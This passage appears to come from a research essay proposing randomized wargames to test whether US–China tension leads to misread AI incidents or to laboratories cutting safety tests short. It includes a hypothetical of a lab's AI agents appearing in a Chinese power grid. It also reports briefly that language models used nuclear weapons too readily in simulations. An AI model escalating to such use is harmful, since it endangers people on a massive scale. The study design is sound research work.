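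Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking about particular events over a short period. They could estimate the chance that a leading American laboratory delays a model by at least 60 days for safety reasons in 2027, first assuming that the two governments renew their trade truce in January and then assuming that they let it lapse. They should make the same assumptions about AI progress both times. This would test only a small part of the argument, but within a year people could check the estimate for whichever assumption about the truce proved correct.

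### An exercise that would isolate tension

A better test would start with a plausible incident. For example, AI agents from an American laboratory could appear in a Chinese power company's network while the laboratory's new model still has three weeks of scheduled safety tests left. One team would play Chinese officials, another would play American officials, and a third would run the laboratory.

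The organisers would write two versions of the background. In the calm one, the trade truce has held and the presidents have met recently. In the tense one, the truce has collapsed and both navies are on alert near Taiwan. The incident, the technical evidence, the American lead and the military balance would be the same in both. The organisers would assign each group a version at random, and players would not know that another existed.

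Before the first game, the organisers would publish what they planned to measure. They could record how likely the Chinese team thinks it is that the intrusion was deliberate, how long it waits before retaliating, whether the American team shares evidence, and whether the laboratory cuts its safety tests short. The laboratory's decision matters because a game with only diplomats could not test the claim that hostility makes developers less careful. Those judging the results should not know which background a group had.

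The test would need many more runs than most scenarios get. If Chinese teams retaliated in 30% of calm games and 50% of tense ones, researchers would need about 93 games of each version, or 186 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the games matched RAND's sessions in size and length, they would take about 5,000 player-hours, more than three times the total that Girven reported. This would be expensive but feasible for an organisation that has already run hundreds of games.

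It would be cheaper to start by having each player decide privately before any discussion. If the difference between individuals were as large as in the example, about 186 players would be enough, roughly the number in 14 RAND sessions. The result would show how tension affects a person's first reaction, but not how it affects groups of officials, who may calm each other down or encourage each other to take risks. Language models could play thousands of games at little cost, but they used nuclear weapons too readily in Payne's simulations to be good substitutes for officials.

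The organisers could then add the incident channel as a second factor by giving a working channel to half the groups in each version. If the channel reduced retaliation as much in tense games as in calm ones, governments could make accidents less dangerous without first improving relations. If it helped only in calm games, it would be a weak substitute for better relations.

Such an experiment would give better evidence about misread accidents than about racing. A laboratory's haste builds up over years through investment, hiring and competition for customers, and players can't reproduce much of that in two hours. Researchers could test the argument about racing more directly by comparing how long real companies spend on safety tests before and after a sudden change in US–China relations, if the companies publish the dates.
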